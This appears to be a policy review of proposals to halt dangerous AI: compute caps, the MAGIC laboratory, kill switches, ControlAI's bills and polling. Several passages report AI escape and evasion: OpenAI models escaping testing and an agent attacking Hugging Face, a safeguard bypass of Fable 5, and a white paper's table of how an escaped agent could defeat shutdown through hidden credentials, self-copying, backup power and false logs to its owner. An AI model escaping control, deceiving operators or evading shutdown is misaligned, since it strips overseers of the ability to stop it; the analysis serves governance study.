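- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regulator.
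- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

Belfield argues for a joint project mainly because of cost. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly what a city of a million people uses, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that. The realistic choice would then be between giant projects run by companies, by single governments or by an alliance, and Belfield thinks an alliance could be the safest and most legitimate.

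This design keeps the inspectors separate from the developer, which is a clear improvement on MAGIC. It is also easier to start, because the partnership would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield still expects building the institutions to take years or decades.

Belfield's partnership would not do what Miotti and Wasil want most, though, because it would keep training larger models and leave China outside until the last stage, with a strong incentive to race. MAGIC would bring in the United States and China at the beginning, which would end the race if they agreed but achieve very little if they did not. Belfield's gradual path is too slow for anyone who thinks the next few generations of models could be catastrophic, while anyone who doubts that could object that MAGIC gives an untested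 institution extraordinary power.

### The emergency system

The kill switch in "Taking Control" is a procedure for detecting danger, raising an alarm and responding.

Detection would rely on government monitoring of large data centres, audits, a direct line to developers and legal protection for whistleblowers. If officials concluded that the risk had passed an agreed level or that a catastrophe was imminent, they would alert MAGIC and the governments concerned. Regulators would then tell the developer, or the company supplying the computing power, to stop a training run or withdraw access to a model. Nobody has set that level, and officials would struggle to measure the risk.

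Governments would hold a drill every few months. In Miotti and Wasil's example, the drill imagines that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks. Officials contact OpenAI, arrange to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes, and time how long it takes. The draft treaty would require every member to test such emergency plans regularly and would add a hotline between national leaders.

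The first step would be a national version, set up once one major country had imposed its own compute cap. Developers would register every project above a certain amount of compute in a government database. A small team would monitor the risks and stay in direct contact with the executives and researchers at each company. This requires no treaty and no agreement about superintelligence, so a government could adopt it even if it rejected MAGIC.

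The OpenAI incident of July 2026 exposes a gap in the plan. Miotti and Wasil want powers to halt training runs and withdraw models from the public, but OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing, before any public release. Officials monitoring a list of training runs might not have noticed the escape. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to be OpenAI's.

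### Who may order a shutdown

In June 2026 the United States carried out something close to the ChatGPT drill in response to a real security concern. According to Roll Call, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and could get it to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic then redeployed the models.

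Miotti and Wasil were right that a government could get a deployed model withdrawn by putting pressure on one company. One government did this without a kill switch law, using a tool designed for another purpose. Its order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration*, wrote in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. With the registry in "Taking Control", developers would at least have known in advance whether the rules applied to them.

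In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an explicit shutdown power. Their AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

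The bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition could include a user tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack, which most researchers would call misuse. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

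Britain, which Miotti and Wasil had hoped would lead, refused to create such a power. Members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The government's reason was that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the country from superintelligence built in the United States.

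They are right about superintelligence, but the argument is not enough to support the government's position. Withdrawing a model in Britain could still stop people there from using it to attack a hospital, which would be worthwhile even if other countries did nothing. The government has not been consistent about foreign companies either. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI policy.

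### Whether the order would work

A legal power to order a shutdown is useless if nobody can carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Who acts | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or business using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
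| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the data centre | Operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal authority |
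| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves to computers abroad |

In June the Commerce Department needed only Anthropic's cooperation. Colgan and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which a medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over this copy. A law that required the developer to keep a kill switch would help only if the switch also worked on customers' copies.

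Cutting the power would not be a reliable last resort. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it quickly and legally. Officials might not know where the agent was running, because using a model takes far less compute than training it, so the agent could run at many smaller sites. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. An agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could issue orders would probably survive anyway.

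Models that anyone can download are even harder to shut down. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Even if ordered to, the developer could not recall the copies. A kill switch for such a model would have to operate before publication, or apply to whoever supplied the computing power to run it.

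Colgan and colleagues complain that existing proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Miotti and Wasil's drills are a partial exception, because they would show how long an order takes to carry out. But withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes would test only how well a willing company can shut down a model on known computers. A more useful drill would start with an unreachable customer running an agent at an unknown site.

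## What governments and ControlAI did with the proposals

"Taking Control" called for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit. Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States or Britain to impose a national compute cap immediately and set up its own shutdown system. Whichever country acted first would draft the treaty and present it at a second summit six months after Bletchley.

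No country took the first step. On 30 October 2023, the day before the paper appeared, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap. The order did not ban any training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Grading the summits

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. On Miotti and Wasil's scale, an "adequate" outcome required everyone attending to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk, and to agree in principle to limit scaling, require proof of safety and work towards an international regime. An "excellent" outcome required concrete scaling limits and a commitment to end the race to AGI.

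The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems controlling AI, but they did not mention extinction. They set no limits and asked developers only to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing risks. By Miotti and Wasil's criteria, that makes the result "insufficient". The grade is a little harsh, because their description of an insufficient summit includes a failure to agree on common principles, and the United States and China signed the same text.

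The Seoul summit of May 2024 took place around the time countries were supposed to be reading the proposed treaty. Instead, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments were responsible scaling policies under another name, now backed by governments, which is what Miotti and Wasil had feared. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. By November 2024 there was no treaty to sign, and in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign even the non-binding statement of the next summit, in Paris.

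### A Narrow Path

ControlAI published a longer, three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, humanity would develop very powerful AI once scientists know how to keep it under human control.

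Under Phase 0, countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the environment they run in. Developers would have to keep their models bounded and predictable, get a licence for any model above a certain size, and make a valid safety case before deployment. Independent national regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

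Training compute matters less here than in the 2023 paper, which forbade crossing the upper threshold. It now mainly determines who needs a licence. Unlike a fixed compute cap, a ban on self-improving AI does not become looser as algorithms improve. However, officials cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has used one model to improve the next, while they can count chips.

One early reader thought the ban on AI improving AI would be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the rule to "found systems", meaning AI found by a mathematical optimisation process rather than written as code by people. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system are found systems. The narrower rule would exempt ordinary software, but it would still affect any company that uses a coding assistant to build its next model.

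The research body in Phase 1 is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Like MAGIC, it would bring member countries' researchers into one project and do work that private companies could not. But ControlAI had a separate commission oversee the international limits, which removes the worst conflict of interest in MAGIC's design.

The shutdown rules stayed close to those of 2023, except that cloud companies would have to build the means to switch models off. A reader worried that companies would hesitate to shut down a popular model because it would cost them a lot, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. ControlAI's plan also mentions controls built into chips, which might eventually make it possible for the regulator to hold the switch.

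### How such a treaty could fail in China

A critic who considered how *A Narrow Path* would work in China's political system doubted that independent regulators could exist there. Chinese agencies answer to the Party, and their enforcement tends to follow its campaigns. A regulator might begin by excusing one under-reported training run and end up overlooking a project to build superintelligence.

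Local officials are another problem because they gain from growth and prestige and might shield a successful laboratory from inspectors. The critic's best evidence is China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan, during which local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A central government can therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to carry it out.

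Companies might also evade a compute threshold by training several smaller models on grey-market chips and merging them. This is the least convincing scenario, because merging separately trained models usually brings only modest gains. Hiding a cluster of chips, or using more computation when running the model, would be more practical.

The most serious objection is that China's incentive to comply weakens as it learns to make its own chips instead of relying on foreign ones. The 2023 paper has the same problem, since it relies on export controls to bring countries in. Only Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* discusses states breaking the agreement. The critic wanted rewards for compliance from the start, including access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of any profits from AGI.

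The critic did not think a treaty with China was hopeless, and suspected the United States and its companies might be the bigger obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry offers a workable model. International inspectors work alongside its regulators, which are not independent, and check what they report.

### The campaign in Parliament

In late 2024 ControlAI began approaching British legislators one at a time. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to design specific policies against superintelligence, then explain the danger to everyone involved in making law and ask each of them to take a public position. The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft.

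ControlAI began its British campaign with about three people and no parliamentary contacts. The number of lawmakers supporting the campaign passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" on 30 July, so recruitment had probably slowed.

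Among politicians who had not already supported the campaign, nearly half signed after a meeting. lgonza compares this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians, and concludes that ControlAI's effort is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The speed is impressive, but whether the comparison is fair depends on what each campaign asked politicians to sign.

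ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban, a compute cap or an international laboratory. A politician could sign it while opposing every proposal in the 2023 paper, so the 125 signatures show only concern about superintelligence and support for some form of binding regulation.

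ControlAI also had much less access to ministers than the industry did. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. The campaign did brief the Prime Minister's office, which also received its draft bill.

The meetings led to activity in Parliament. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to prevent superintelligence from being developed in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

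In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, advised by ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and 11 other MPs supported it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. This is the clearest case of a proposal from "Taking Control" reaching a legislature, although the amendment would have given the shutdown power to one government and did not include MAGIC.

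### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) report that ControlAI drafted it.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This is narrower than the 2023 draft treaty's ban on AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. But nobody can safely wait to see whether a system meets the definition, so most of the bill deals with what ControlAI calls precursors:

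- Resources, chiefly computing power. Large providers would record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- Skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when an AI system can do these without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants, chiefly AI systems that carry out AI research with substantial autonomy.

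Individuals who tried to build superintelligence, or recklessly risked building it, could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research.

| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | ControlAI's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC | Superintelligence for 20 years, AI that improves AI, and AI that can escape | Superintelligence and automated AI research |
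| Use of compute | A cap, with a lower threshold for regulation | Licences above a certain size | Records of who uses AI chips |
| Safety requirement | Developer proves safety before building and release | Licence, and a safety case before deployment | Developer follows precautions set by a minister |
| Shutdown | Orders to developers or compute providers, with drills every few months | Orders to developers or compute providers | Emergency directions, with exercises every six months |
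| International developer | MAGIC | GUARD | None |

Of the paper's proposals, the emergency shutdown powers have survived best. A minister could order a company to stop using a system that was approaching a dangerous level of capability, even if the company had broken no law. Each order could last up to six months, and the minister would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

The burden of proof changed more. Miotti and Wasil demanded evidence from developers that their models were safe, which nobody knew how to produce. Under the bill, a minister would instead prescribe precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of training data, and would have to explain to Parliament why they were adequate and no stricter than necessary. If a developer's work had nevertheless materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume a substantial risk. These rules are easier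 to apply, but they leave much of the technical justification to the government.

The bans could prohibit useful work. A British security firm that deliberately trained an AI to break into computer systems to test its customers' defences would be improving a forbidden skill, and good intentions are no defence under the bill. The draft also mistakenly links the penalty for ignoring a minister's precautions to section 13(7), which requires the minister to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which creates the offence.

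The territorial limit is harder to fix. Sobel argued that Britain could not be sovereign if somebody built superintelligence within its borders, but the offences do not cover work done wholly abroad. The bill therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year. It also calls for inspections and for measures to persuade other countries to join, which partly answers the critic of *A Narrow Path*.

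On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). ControlAI published the letter. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the longer list of campaign supporters, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill.

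On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it and did not consider it the "right approach", but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Without government support, a backbench MP's bill rarely gets enough debating time to pass. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, and the bill has not become law.

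### The American bills

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity. A moratorium on data centres limits the supply of computing power, but it does not limit how much of the existing supply a company may use to train one model.

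Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September and unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This is close to the 2023 demand that a regulator be satisfied first. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

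The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is much broader than the British one. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A court could reasonably decide that models already on sale qualify, in which case a law against future superintelligence would also ban current products.

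ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the bill a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, lower costs for families and productivity. This objection is strong against the bill's broad definition and the pause, but weaker against its other category, AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, because few people would want such a system even if it lowered prices.

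Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but it has not become law and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

ControlAI's part in the American bills is much less clear than its part in the British one. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza, and Pinsent Masons reports that it was working with legislators abroad on similar bans. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, does not mention ControlAI, and there is no good reason to credit it with writing the legislation.

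### What Miotti asks for now

On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Miotti urged governments in TIME to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In June, Miotti had argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). This gives countries a good reason to want a treaty, but it is less persuasive to a government that believes it can control such a system or that its rival is about to build one.

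ControlAI's 2026 bill has no FLOP limit and no international developer. It would still require the government to seek an agreement to restrict and monitor computing power, but ControlAI no longer proposes a specific number. Miotti has not renounced the older plan, and kept both the cap and MAGIC in the 2025 revision of the paper.

The bill's larger change is to drop the developer. It has no exemption for an authorised laboratory and applies to the government itself, so a British branch of MAGIC that tried to build superintelligence would be committing a crime. This meets the objection to exempting MAGIC from the ban. But MAGIC was also meant to provide the benefits of more powerful AI, and without it ControlAI can only point people who want those benefits to specialised systems in science and medicine.

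### What the polls asked

In their 2023 paper, Miotti and Wasil claim "strong support among the British and American public" for their proposals, citing surveys from both countries. The AI Policy Institute, an American group, found that 82% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development, against 8% who wanted to speed it up. In a British survey that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, 78% supported a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI, and 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities".

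None of these results measures support for a cap at 10^24 FLOP or for giving one organisation a monopoly on advanced AI. Someone could support a global watchdog that only inspects companies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants, or want slower development without wanting to lose access to ChatGPT. The 74% figure comes closest to measuring support for the paper's aim, but it does not show that people would accept the measures the paper proposes.

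A later YouGov poll for ControlAI, in January 2025, asked about more specific laws. Of the British adults surveyed, 87% would require developers to prove their systems safe before release, which is close to one of the 2023 proposals. Three-quarters would ban AI that can escape its environment, and 63% would ban AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. Both bans resemble rules in *A Narrow Path*. A smaller majority, 60%, would outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. However, ControlAI paid for the survey, and respondents did not have to choose between a ban and the medical or economic benefits they might lose.
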